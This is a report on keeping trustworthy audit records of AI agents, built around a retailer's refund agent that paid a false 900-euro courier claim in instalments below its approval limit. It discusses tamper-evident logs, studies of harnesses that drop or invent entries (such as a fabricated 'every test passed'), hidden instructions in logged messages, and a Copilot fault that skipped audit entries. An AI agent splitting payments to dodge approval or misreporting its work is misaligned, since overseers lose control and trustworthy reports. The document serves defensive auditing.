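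In their prototype, an invented health insurance claim passed between four parties, and signing and checking each request added about 2 milliseconds and just under a kilobyte. The full set of security checks took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network time. The prototype did not check whether each agent passed on less authority than it had received.

A receipt doesn't prove that a claim is true or show who at the courier was responsible for it. To establish either, the retailer needs access to some of the courier's records, and it can require that access in the contract.

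| Contract term | What the retailer gains |
|---|---|
| A separate credential for each courier agent | It can tell the claims agent from other software |
| A reference number on every message | The courier can find its own entries without exposing its systems |
| Log retention for an agreed period | The entries still exist when a dispute starts |
| Entries for a disputed claim within five working days | It can extend the trail beyond the boundary |
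| Inspection by an outside auditor both sides accept | Someone can check entries that the courier considers confidential |
| Notice before the agent or its permissions change | It can update its inventory |

The third and fourth terms matter most. A large courier may well refuse to let a small customer inspect its systems, but it has less reason to refuse to share a few log entries about a claim it made itself.

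If the courier refuses everything, the retailer can still record each message as it arrives, with the key used, the time and a hash. It can send the courier a daily list of claims received and paid, so mistakes come up within a day and the courier finds it harder to dispute the list months later. It can also check claims against records the claims agent doesn't control, such as the customer's confirmation of delivery.

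None of this replaces the missing log, so the retailer should reduce the claims agent's influence over the retailer's money. It could require a person to approve every courier claim. At two minutes each, 20 claims would take a manageable 40 minutes a day. Or it could accept claims only through a web form that requires a named courier employee to sign in, although that employee might approve whatever the claims agent prepared without checking it.

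### The 900-euro claim, rebuilt

Suppose the retailer had put these links in place before the courier's claim arrived on 14 October, but not yet the limit on each claim's total. The joined entries might look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Written by | Event | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The courier | Something prompts the claims agent to make a claim | Courier's reference number |
| 10:01:58 | Message channel | Signed message 5512 asks for 900 euros on claim C-7731 | Opens the trace |
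| 10:02:03 | Order system | The refund agent looks up the order | Parent: message 5512 |
| 10:02:09 | Photograph sub-agent | It reports damage to the parcel | Parent: the refund agent's handover |
| 10:02:17 | Harness | A refund of 180 euros times out | Claim number |
| 10:02:31 | Harness and payment service | 180 euros paid; claim total 180 | Payment reference P-90412 |
| 10:02:34 | Harness and payment service | 180 euros paid; claim total 360 | Its own payment reference |
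| 10:02:37 to 10:02:43 | Harness and payment service | Three more payments; claim total 900 | Their own payment references |
| 10:02:50 | Message channel | The refund agent confirms payment to the claims agent | Task ID, shared with the courier |

The retailer's entries all have the same trace ID, and together they show several things that the refund agent's log alone couldn't. The claims agent asked for 900 euros in a single message and didn't mention instalments, so the split began in the refund agent's run. The total passed 200 euros at 10:02:34, and the trace contains no approval. The payment service has no payment matching the attempt that timed out, so the retailer lost 900 euros, not 1,080.

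The tokens show that the refund agent acted on the authority of the head of customer service. The authorisation record should show whether that authority covered payments to couriers, which will matter when the retailer works out who was responsible.

The first row is still blank. The signature on message 5512 shows that the request came from someone with the courier's key, and the retailer can send the courier its reference number, the task ID and the time of arrival. If the courier cooperates, its entries will go above the message and may show whether a person, another agent or a faulty parcel record prompted the false claim.

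## Making sure the record is true and complete

The rebuilt trail for the 900-euro claim is useful only if people can trust its entries. The refund agent's harness writes them to an ordinary database, so staff with access could change 180 euros to 80 without leaving a trace. The harness could also have recorded the wrong amount or nothing. Cryptography can detect later changes with little effort, but catching an entry that was false or missing from the start requires a record that somebody else wrote.

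### How a hash chain exposes a changed amount

A tamper-evident log is built so that people can detect later changes to it. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the software computes each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash.

As a toy example, suppose a system calculates each entry's code by multiplying the previous code by 3, adding the refund amount and keeping the last three digits. Now suppose someone later changes the second of three refunds from 180 euros to 80.

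| Entry | Original amount | Original code | Amount after the edit | Code recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 045 | 45 | 045 |
| 2 | 180 | 315 | 80 | 215 |
| 3 | 60 | 005 | 60 | 705 |

If the editor changes only the amount, the second entry no longer matches its code. If the editor also replaces that code with 215, the third entry no longer matches its code. If the editor replaces both codes, the whole chain is consistent, and only someone who had kept the old final code, 005, could detect the change.

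Under the toy rule, a refund of 1,180 euros would produce the same code as one of 180. Real logs apply a much stronger function, such as SHA-256, to the whole entry. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, also numbers its entries. Its checker recomputes the hash chain from the start and reports the first break, and whether it is a gap in the numbering or a changed entry. Someone with enough access can still rewrite the whole table, so the system lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage.

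### Signatures, Merkle trees and outside timestamps

The logging software can also sign each entry with a private key, as the claims agent does with its messages. A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed exactly that entry. If the key is stored on the same server as the log, an intruder can alter an entry and sign it again.

A Merkle tree lets the retailer prove that one entry belongs to a large batch without showing anyone the rest. The software hashes every entry into a code, then hashes the codes in pairs until a single code, the root, remains. To check one entry, an outsider needs the entry, the root and roughly one extra code for each level of the tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives a seven-entry example in which three extra codes are enough to check the fourth entry. If the retailer's refunds produce 12,000 entries a day,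 14 extra codes would be enough to check one entry in a day's batch. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

Laurie and colleagues describe a protocol for public logs of website security certificates. They warn that a dishonest log operator could show different versions of the log to different people, so users still have to trust the operator.

An outside timestamp limits how far back anyone can rewrite the log. The retailer sends a hash to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement of the time. This is evidence that the data existed before that moment, as Adams and colleagues (2001) explain in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The timestamp doesn't show when the refund took place.

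| Method | What it proves | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | The entries still match the latest hash | Whoever keeps the copy of that hash |
| Signature | Someone with the key signed this exact entry | Everyone who can use the key |
| Merkle tree | This entry belongs to this batch | Whoever publishes the root, to give everyone the same one |
| Outside timestamp | The data existed before a certain time | The timestamp authority |

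### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity on four levels.

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0: none | Anyone with access can change entries undetected |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them |
| 2: hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system |

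The retailer is at level 0. Aegis, the system that intercepts tool calls, reaches level 3. Its median delay is 8.3 milliseconds for the whole check, including a network round trip and the policy decision. Across 1,000 calls, 1% took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Sealing an entry accounts for very little of the delay, judging by the much faster recorder described below.

The levels measure protection against later changes. They don't depend on who wrote the entries, so a harness that writes and signs false entries could still reach level 3.

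### Why a seal can't show that a log is complete

A seal, meaning a hash chain or signature over a log, shows that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it, but not that the entries were true or that none were missing. Alzahrani and Alaskar found the same weakness in Connexin, whose ledger looked authoritative but recorded the wrong agent.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a log alone can't establish that every action was recorded. To apply the argument to the retailer, suppose the October log contains 30 refunds above the limit, each with a manager's approval. The agent may have made only those 30, or it may have made a 31st without approval that the harness left out. The log, its hashes and its signatures would be identical in both cases, so nobody can use them alone to confirm that every large refund had approval.

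A single payment above the limit with no recorded approval disproves the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete and the agent's team can't alter it. Confirming the claim is harder because it requires an independent record that would have shown any unapproved payment.

In an invented case from the same paper, an office agent's signed log passes every check and records three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth by another route, the log may have lost its entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Because people and the agent share that account, the auditor can't tell which, so Zhao and colleagues leave the verdict open. If the agent had its own account, the auditor could at least rule out staff who don't have its credentials.

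### What harnesses leave out of their own records

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who wasn't present can check the record a harness writes. They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, most of them for coding, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework wrote the log itself. The other 13 kept no such log. A language model read the code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A second company's model agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found that none of the frameworks passed.

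Next, they added a hash chain to aider, a coding tool, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs, the tool left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never written, reporting that every test had passed. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's check.

Harnesses also lose information without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, the harness rejects them and prompts the model to send just one, but it saves neither the model's reply nor the rejection. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing, affecting 19 of 28 records. The records looked orderly and contained nothing false, so a reader had no reason to suspect a gap.

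This fault depended on the model as well as the harness. Across all the harnesses and three models, Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones, and nearly all came from SWE-agent. SWE-agent produced 4 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An update to the vendor's model could introduce the fault into the retailer's log even if the harness stayed the same, so the retailer should repeat its staged run after each update.

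### What a careful reader can detect

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could spot a false record. They ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks, twice each, for 140 primary runs. Three AI models read the records and named the fault in the code that each run was meant to fix. The models then looked for alterations in 115 pairs of records, each with one unchanged copy and one in which an entry had been removed, changed or added. Separate groups of people did both jobs on smaller samples or with several readers per record.

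| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called a clean record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| Human panels | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but wrongly flagged two in five clean records. Claude had the best balance between catching alterations and avoiding false alarms, but still missed half of the alterations. The human panel, which decided each case by a majority of three, missed nearly two-thirds.

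The models also overstated the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of 14 records that lacked a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. A record can therefore be very useful for finding out what went wrong with a task but still be poor proof that events happened as described.

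### The second writer

Dai and colleagues' remedy is a second writer, a recorder outside the harness that keeps its own account of the same run. It sits at two points that the harness has to pass through:

- **Between the harness and the model.** It records every request the harness sends and every reply the model returns.
- **Between the harness and the computer it works on.** It records each program that starts, each file that changes and whether a program reported success or failure.

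Software then compares this account, called the ledger, with the harness's record, so a person only needs to look at the differences. Anything that appears only in the ledger may have been omitted from the record, while anything that appears only in the record may have been invented or rewritten.

The recorder needs both positions because a harness could also mislead the model. In one experiment, the researchers made a harness report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record, so the false result also appeared in the model traffic. From the second position, the recorder caught all 11 false reports because the test program had returned a failure code, and it raised no alarm on 14 honest runs.

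The researchers fixed the comparison rules before any of the main test's runs. They ran three harnesses with GPT-5.5 and altered 66 of the 84 resulting records. The comparison reported 64 of the 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 records in their unaltered form as containing something false. It did report missing tool calls in 15 of the unaltered records, but SWE-agent had in fact omitted those calls. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, the researchers also compared 199 clean records with ledgers from different runs, and the software flagged every one.

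The second writer can also work against a determined attacker. A model that had been given the rules tried to add 100 false entries without being detected, and the original check caught 65. After a one-line fix between the two rounds, the check caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

### Costs and limits of the second writer

Each model call took about a millisecond longer. In principle, the ledger needs 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checks. The prototype used 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the prototype kept every version.

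Setting up the software also takes work. Each record format needed its own rule of 15 to 26 lines, plus exemptions for text that the harness itself legitimately writes. In an earlier test on 115 unfamiliar records, the software flagged 37 clean ones. The researchers then added more exemptions, which cut the number to one. The retailer should expect a similar period of false alarms with each new harness.

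The study used only coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes, and one organisation operated everything, including the ledger, which it could have rewritten. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise points out that if an operator runs an append-only log on its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

A partial solution is to compare the ledger with the model provider's stored copy of each call, which the operator can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved copies of all 708 calls in the main test, and each matched the ledger exactly. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies for only about 73% of the calls. The provider's copies also leave out what the harness did with the model's replies.

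### Agent Flight Recorder and public anchoring

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) addresses the case where two companies dispute what an agent did and neither trusts the other's servers. Its system links events in a hash chain, groups them into Merkle trees of 100 and publishes each batch's root on a public blockchain, a step called anchoring. The blockchain holds only 32-byte codes, so it reveals nothing about customers or payments.

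The researchers tested each layer by tampering with ten positions in a log of 10,000 invented events.

| Protection | Edited entries detected | Deleted entries detected | Second, conflicting history detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Hash chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| All of these, with public anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% |

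The chain failed to detect a change at one position in ten, the last, because no later entry existed to reveal it. Detecting a conflicting history requires a copy of the root that the operator can't replace.

Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. At the prices the researchers assumed, anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The retailer's 12,000 daily entries would cost roughly 28 cents or $826 a day. With batches of 100, the retailer would publish a root about every 12 minutes and could still rewrite any entries made since the last one.

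Most companies don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits. Two companies that can agree on a neutral party may find a timestamp authority or a transparency log simpler and cheaper. Public anchoring is worth considering when they have no such agreement. The retailer and the courier could do something even simpler and send each other a signed root every evening. Each would then notice if the other rewrote an old entry.

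Public anchoring does not help make the record complete, and Flight Recorder explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. If a payment bypasses the recorder, the blockchain will preserve a log that omits it. The paper suggests that special hardware could later prove to outsiders that the recorder ran the published code, which would make a bypass harder. Flight Recorder works well with the second writer because anchoring can protect the second writer's ledger from its own operator.

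Messages between agents can also reveal gaps in the record. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) has every agent sign its messages and cite the earlier messages it is acting on. If the refund agent's confirmation cites message 5512 and that message isn't in the record, the checker knows which message is missing. This works only if another message cites the missing one and both companies have adopted the system.

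### Matching the log with payment and model records

The retailer can get much of the benefit of a second writer from existing records. Zhao and colleagues advise naming an independent recorder for every type of consequential action and routinely comparing its records with the agent's log.

| Action | Independent record | Details to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Payment service | Reference, amount, recipient |
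| Email to a customer | Mail gateway | Recipient, time, hash of any attachment |
| Software change | Code repository | The change and who merged it |
| Manager's approval | A separate approval system | Approver, amount, claim number |
| Request to the model | Model provider | The full request and reply |

The matching relies on shared identifiers, such as the payment reference and claim number. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a financial institution whose agents logged their tool calls while checking new customers' identities. Auditors couldn't reliably trace a rejected application back to those calls because the log didn't contain the case number. Once the developers added it to every call, internal auditors could reconstruct any case using only that number.

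A daily routine for refunds could look like this:

1. Someone outside the team that runs the agent exports the day's payments directly from the payment service. The agent's team shouldn't supply the list, since it is the party under review.
2. Software checks the log's hash chain and compares the latest hash with the copy stored elsewhere.
3. It looks for a log entry for every payment, then for a payment for every entry marked "paid". It compares the amount and recipient each time.
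4. For attempts that timed out and have no payment reference, it searches by claim number, amount and time.
5. It retrieves the model provider's copies of the day's calls and compares them with the harness's transcripts in both directions.
6. A named person investigates each difference and records the explanation, or marks it "unresolved".

Comparing daily totals isn't enough. If the log omits one 180-euro refund and includes another for the same amount that never happened, the number of refunds and the total will still match.

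The fifth step catches things that payment records can't. If the harness refused the model's request for 900 euros without logging it, no money moved and the payment service would have no record of it, but the provider's copy would still contain the request. The retailer should check in its contract whether the provider stores these copies, for how long, and whether the retailer can retrieve them by call number. If it can retrieve only some, sample size matters. When one run in 100 has a missing reply, a random sample of 50 runs has only a 39% chance of including such a run, while a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance.

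Most differences will probably have innocent explanations, but they call for different responses.

| Difference | Possible explanations | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A payment has no log entry | The harness failed to log it, or someone else used the agent's account | Which credentials made the payment |
| An entry marked "paid" has no payment | The payment is still being processed, or the entry is false | The payment service again the next day |
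| The amounts differ | A fee, a partial refund or an altered entry | The hash chain |
| A model reply is missing from the transcript | The harness refused or dropped it | Whether other runs lack similar replies |

When a record is missing, the reviewer shouldn't assume the agent broke a rule. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting such cases as undecidable, naming the record that would have settled the question, and treating its loss as a separate fault.

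### How much protection each agent needs

The retailer can choose protection by asking how much damage a false record could hide, and who might want to falsify it.

| Situation | Reasonable protection |
|---|---|
| Drafting assistant, where staff send every reply | Append-only log, with the mail gateway's records as a second source |
| Coding agent | Hash chain, compared with the code repository |
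| Refunds within the claim limit | Hash chain, a daily copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere, and daily matching with payments |
| Refunds above the limit | The same, with signed entries and a separate system for approvals |
| Claims from the courier | Signed messages and a daily exchange of roots |
| An agent that can move large sums or whose harness the retailer can't inspect | A full second writer, with an outside timestamp on its ledger |

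A full second writer often costs too much to justify for low-risk agents. The drafting assistant, for example, can't send anything itself, and the mail gateway already keeps what staff send. A complete copy of the assistant's conversations with the model would add storage, maintenance and another collection of customer data, but little extra certainty.

The objection is much weaker against sealing the log. At the speed Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, recording 12,000 entries a day would take less than a second of computing time. Matching refunds with payments also takes little work to automate, because the payment service already keeps its own records.

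The main drawback is the time people spend investigating mismatches. If 1% of the 1,200 daily refunds failed to match and each took five minutes to investigate, the work would take an hour a day. The retailer could reduce that by fixing common causes, such as payments still being processed at midnight. It could also review differences of a few euros just once a week, as long as the software first adds them up by claim and by recipient. Otherwise, someone could again split a large sum into payments small enough to avoid attention.

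## Storing logs and controlling who can read them

The retailer can compare its log with the payment service's records only while it has both. It must decide how long to keep each record, how to remove personal data from a log designed to resist changes, and who may read the rest.

### How much space the log needs

The earlier estimate of ten entries per refund is too low because the message channel, order system, payment service and approval system also add entries. If each refund produces 20 entries of 2 kilobytes (KB), the retailer stores 1,200 × 20 × 2 KB, or 48 megabytes (MB), a day. A full transcript might take up 200 KB per refund.

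| Record | One day | Six months | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entries | 48 MB | 8.8 GB | 53 GB |
| Full transcripts | 240 MB | 44 GB | 263 GB |

All of this would fit on a laptop. If each refund also came with one 3 MB photograph, six months of photographs would take up about 660 GB, 75 times as much as the log entries.

A faulty agent that retries thousands of times could still fill the disk. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires the technical documentation to specify how a system reacts to problems such as a full log. When the log is full, the refund agent should stop paying refunds, because otherwise it would pay out money without a record.

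Storage is cheap, so the main reasons to delete logs are privacy, security and legal exposure. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports a law firm's concern that if a record shows Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, opened certain files for an employee, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files too.

### Setting retention by how long harm takes to appear

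The AI Act's six-month minimum probably doesn't apply to the refund agent, and it would be too short for a yearly review anyway.

It is better to estimate how long a problem could take to surface, then add time to investigate it. The draft European logging standard does something similar for irreversible harm. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* requires companies to keep logs until they can identify the harm and attribute it. CEN, the European standards committee, counts only injury to health and interference with fundamental rights as harm, so the 900-euro loss wouldn't qualify, but the method still works. With invented periods, the retailer's schedule might look like this:

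| Record | Latest likely discovery | Time to investigate | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and transcripts | 3 months, once customers have checked their bank statements | 1 month | 4 months |
| Ordinary refund entries | 13 months, at the yearly review | 3 months | 16 months |
| Everything about courier claims | 24 months, the contract's deadline for disputes | 6 months | 30 months |
| Permissions and limits | 24 months after the permission ends | 6 months | 30 months after it ends |

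In the last row, the retention period starts when the permission ends, because a manager's decision may be years older than a refund that relies on it. If the retailer deleted decision 88 30 months after it was made, a recent refund entry could cite a permission that nobody could check.

When a dispute starts, someone should suspend deletion of every record with that claim number, including the transcripts, until the dispute ends.

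Privacy law, however, favours shorter retention. In its 2021 recommendation on logging, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, generally advises keeping logs of people's use of a system for six months to a year, but accepts longer periods if the organisation can justify them. The retailer should therefore write down the reason for each retention period.

Vendors' default retention periods also need checking. Microsoft keeps its audit logs for other companies' AI applications for 180 days. Six calendar months last at least 181 days, so a company that relied on Microsoft's copy alone for a high-risk system would fall a few days short of the six-month legal minimum.

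### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary and gives people a right to erasure. But deleting an entry breaks the log's hash chain, just as tampering would.

The right to erasure has exceptions. If the customer with the cracked kettle asks for erasure, the retailer may keep what it needs for accounting law or legal claims, which probably includes the amount and the payment reference, but it would struggle to justify keeping a photograph of the customer's kitchen.

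The retailer can handle routine deletion fairly easily by starting a new chain each month and deleting each chain when its retention period ends, keeping only the final hash. Records with different retention periods need separate chains. Erasing one customer's data from the middle of a chain takes more preparation.

The simplest preparation is to store personal data in an ordinary database and put only a random reference number in the log. Deleting the database record then leaves the chain intact, though the reference number remains personal data as long as anyone can connect it to the customer. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, prefers this separation in its draft guidelines on blockchains from April 2025. It advises against putting personal data in a blockchain where that conflicts with data protection principles, and it doesn't accept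 technical impossibility as an excuse for ignoring people's rights. The guidelines cover only blockchains, but a company's own hash chain creates a similar problem.

A log entry can include a photograph's hash along with its reference number, so that reviewers can check that the photograph in the database is the one the agent examined. But if the hashed data is short or predictable, someone can recover it by guessing. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds to find a match. Spain's data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned about such guessing in a joint 2019 paper, which generally treats hashed data as personal data.

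The retailer can prevent guessing by adding a long random secret to the data before hashing it. It stores the secret with the personal data and deletes them together. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the CNIL considered a similar method, a hash made with a secret key. Once the organisation deletes the key, nobody can confirm what the hash represented.

Another remedy is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and build the chain from the encrypted text. When the retailer deletes the key, the text becomes unreadable but the chain can still be verified. The CNIL wrote that this comes close to the effect of erasure, but did not treat the two as strictly the same. The European Data Protection Board still regards encrypted data as personal data and points out that encryption may weaken with time. The method also fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup.

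The retailer controls its own database, so it should usually delete the data directly, and delete the encryption key only for write-once backups that it cannot edit. Each deletion needs its own log entry with the date, the reason and the person who approved it. Auditors can then tell a lawful erasure from a missing record, although they can no longer see what the customer sent.

### Passwords and trade secrets

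Tool calls often contain passwords or access keys. The harness should remove these before it writes the log entry and record only the credential's name, such as "refund agent's payment account". If a password gets into the log, the retailer should change it at once, since deleting the entry wouldn't remove copies in backups or other systems.

Filters can recognise a card number by its format but may miss a password that a customer types in the middle of a sentence, so the full transcripts need tighter access controls than the structured entries. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* notes that if a general audit log exposed Copilot conversations to all administrators, an attacker who took over one administrator's account could harvest company secrets. Splunk sells log analysis software, but the risk is the same whichever company's product is used.

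Trade secrets need the same care. A plain hash wouldn't hide the courier's negotiated price, because someone could hash all 100,000 possible prices up to 1,000 euros and see which one matches.

### Access for each role

The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires organisations to take account of different readers' purposes when they protect logged information. For the retailer, that could mean:

| Reader | What they can read |
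|---|---|
| Refund agent and other working agents | Nothing in the audit log |
| Staff who run the agent | Recent entries, without customers' details |
| Reviewers | Entries and transcripts for the cases they are reviewing |
| Auditors | All entries and access records, with personal data when a case requires it |
| Agent's vendor | An extract about a specific fault, with personal data removed |
| Courier | Entries about its own claims, without the retailer's internal rules |
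| Regulators | Whatever the law entitles them to see |

These readers should not be able to edit entries. The recording software adds new ones, and a scheduled program deletes old ones under rules that someone outside the agent's team has approved. A separate log should record who read which entries, since an employee could otherwise browse customers' messages unnoticed.

If an agent could edit the log, it or an attacker controlling it could hide the agent's mistakes. Read access is also risky, because the refund agent might learn which differences the daily check ignores or see data about customers it isn't serving. The log also contains text from outsiders. If the courier's message included hidden instructions, an agent that read the log weeks later might follow them. In the Connexin study, the compromised agent could read the ledger until the researchers fixed the relay.

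The refund agent does need some history, such as how much it has already paid on a claim, and the harness can supply that one figure. If the retailer wants an AI agent to help search the log, that should be a separate agent that reads a copy of the log and has no tools for making payments or sending messages.

### Staff whose work appears in the log

An audit log also monitors employees, because it records which manager approved a refund, when, and how many seconds the decision took. A retailer that collected this data to investigate payments might be tempted to rank managers by speed, which would encourage them to approve refunds without reading the requests.

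Approval times are still useful evidence. Someone who approves 60 large refunds in a minute can't have checked them, and removing every name would hide that. A reasonable compromise is to show reviewers figures for the whole team and reveal a name only for a documented reason, such as a disputed payment. The retailer should tell staff what it logs and let them see and comment on entries about their own decisions. In Germany, works councils have a legal say in the use of technical systems that can monitor employees' conduct or performance, so the retailer should involve them before it starts logging.

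### The gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log

Widely used commercial products can also have faulty audit logs. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft's Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording the access in the audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, asking Copilot not to link to the file triggered the fault for any file, and it could also happen by accident. An employee about to join a competitor could have used the fault to read documents unnoticed.

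Comparing two records, the usual remedy, would have been difficult here. When Copilot opens a file for a user, the audit log contains a Copilot entry instead of the ordinary entry for opening a file. If that entry omits the file, there is no ordinary entry to compare it with.

Korman reported the fault to Microsoft, which classified it as "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August. By Korman's account, Microsoft declined to give the fault a CVE number, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, because customers didn't need to install anything. In a call on 14 August, Microsoft told Korman it had no plans to disclose the problem. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same fault a year earlier.

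Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix later that August by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. This time, the audit record named the files. This was only one test, but it was independent of Microsoft and Pistachio. Microsoft now states in its documentation that Copilot activity is logged automatically for organisations that have auditing switched on.

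The decision not to notify customers seems hard to defend. Although customers didn't need to install the fix, they needed to know that their older logs were unreliable. An investigator who finds no file name in a Copilot record from before 18 August 2025 should not assume that Copilot opened nothing. The retailer should require its vendors to report logging faults, including the dates and types of entry affected. It can also repeat Korman's test by asking each agent to do its work without mentioning its sources, then checking the log.

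### How far outside access can go

AI companies recently gave outsiders much deeper access than the retailer is likely to get from the courier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have "employee-like access". Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require some redactions.

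A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the evaluators described their terms in detail, Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

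| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many past transcripts, for six weeks | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for six people over four months |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information, in METR's November report | It may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | It may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
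| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | How redactions affected its conclusions |

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. However, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

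OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access falls short of the promise. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Even a generous arrangement can leave the public with little evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still list important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know about some of what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement about what it shows.

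The chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity but accepting that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that a reason not to publish evidence doesn't justify withholding it from a committee.

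Outside readers also create a security risk. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Companies can reduce this risk by having evaluators read records on site instead of taking copies.

The outside auditor in the retailer's contract with the courier could work similarly, reading the claims agent's log at the courier's office. The contract should list what the courier may redact, such as other customers' data and passwords, and let the auditor disclose whether any redaction affected the conclusion. If the courier could redact anything non-public, it could redact the entry that explained the false claim.

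## Choosing which actions need human approval

Approval could have prevented the 900-euro loss, but it takes staff time and delays honest claims, so the retailer has to decide which actions should require it.

### Five criteria

| Criterion | Stronger case for approval | Weaker case |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | A 900-euro claim | A 10-euro refund |
| Reversibility | A transfer to another company | A draft that staff can still edit |
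| Effect on outsiders | Closing a customer's account | Reordering the agent's own task list |
| Novelty | The first claim from a new courier | Another refund for a cracked kettle |
| How often the agent errs | Claims with unclear photographs | Double charges that the payment service confirms |

Novelty matters because an agent's past error rate says little about a kind of case it has never handled.

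The retailer could quickly sort actions using the four categories in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026): spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. These categories describe consequences, so one rule can cover tools from several vendors.

Some actions need approval even though they cause no immediate loss. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that blocks more than twenty kinds of action by default, including switching off logging, changing the agent's own permissions and searching for credentials it could use. For the retailer, the equivalent would be a refund agent raising its own refund limit.

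### A break-even rule

For actions that mainly risk money, approval pays when

error rate × loss × catch rate > cost of one review

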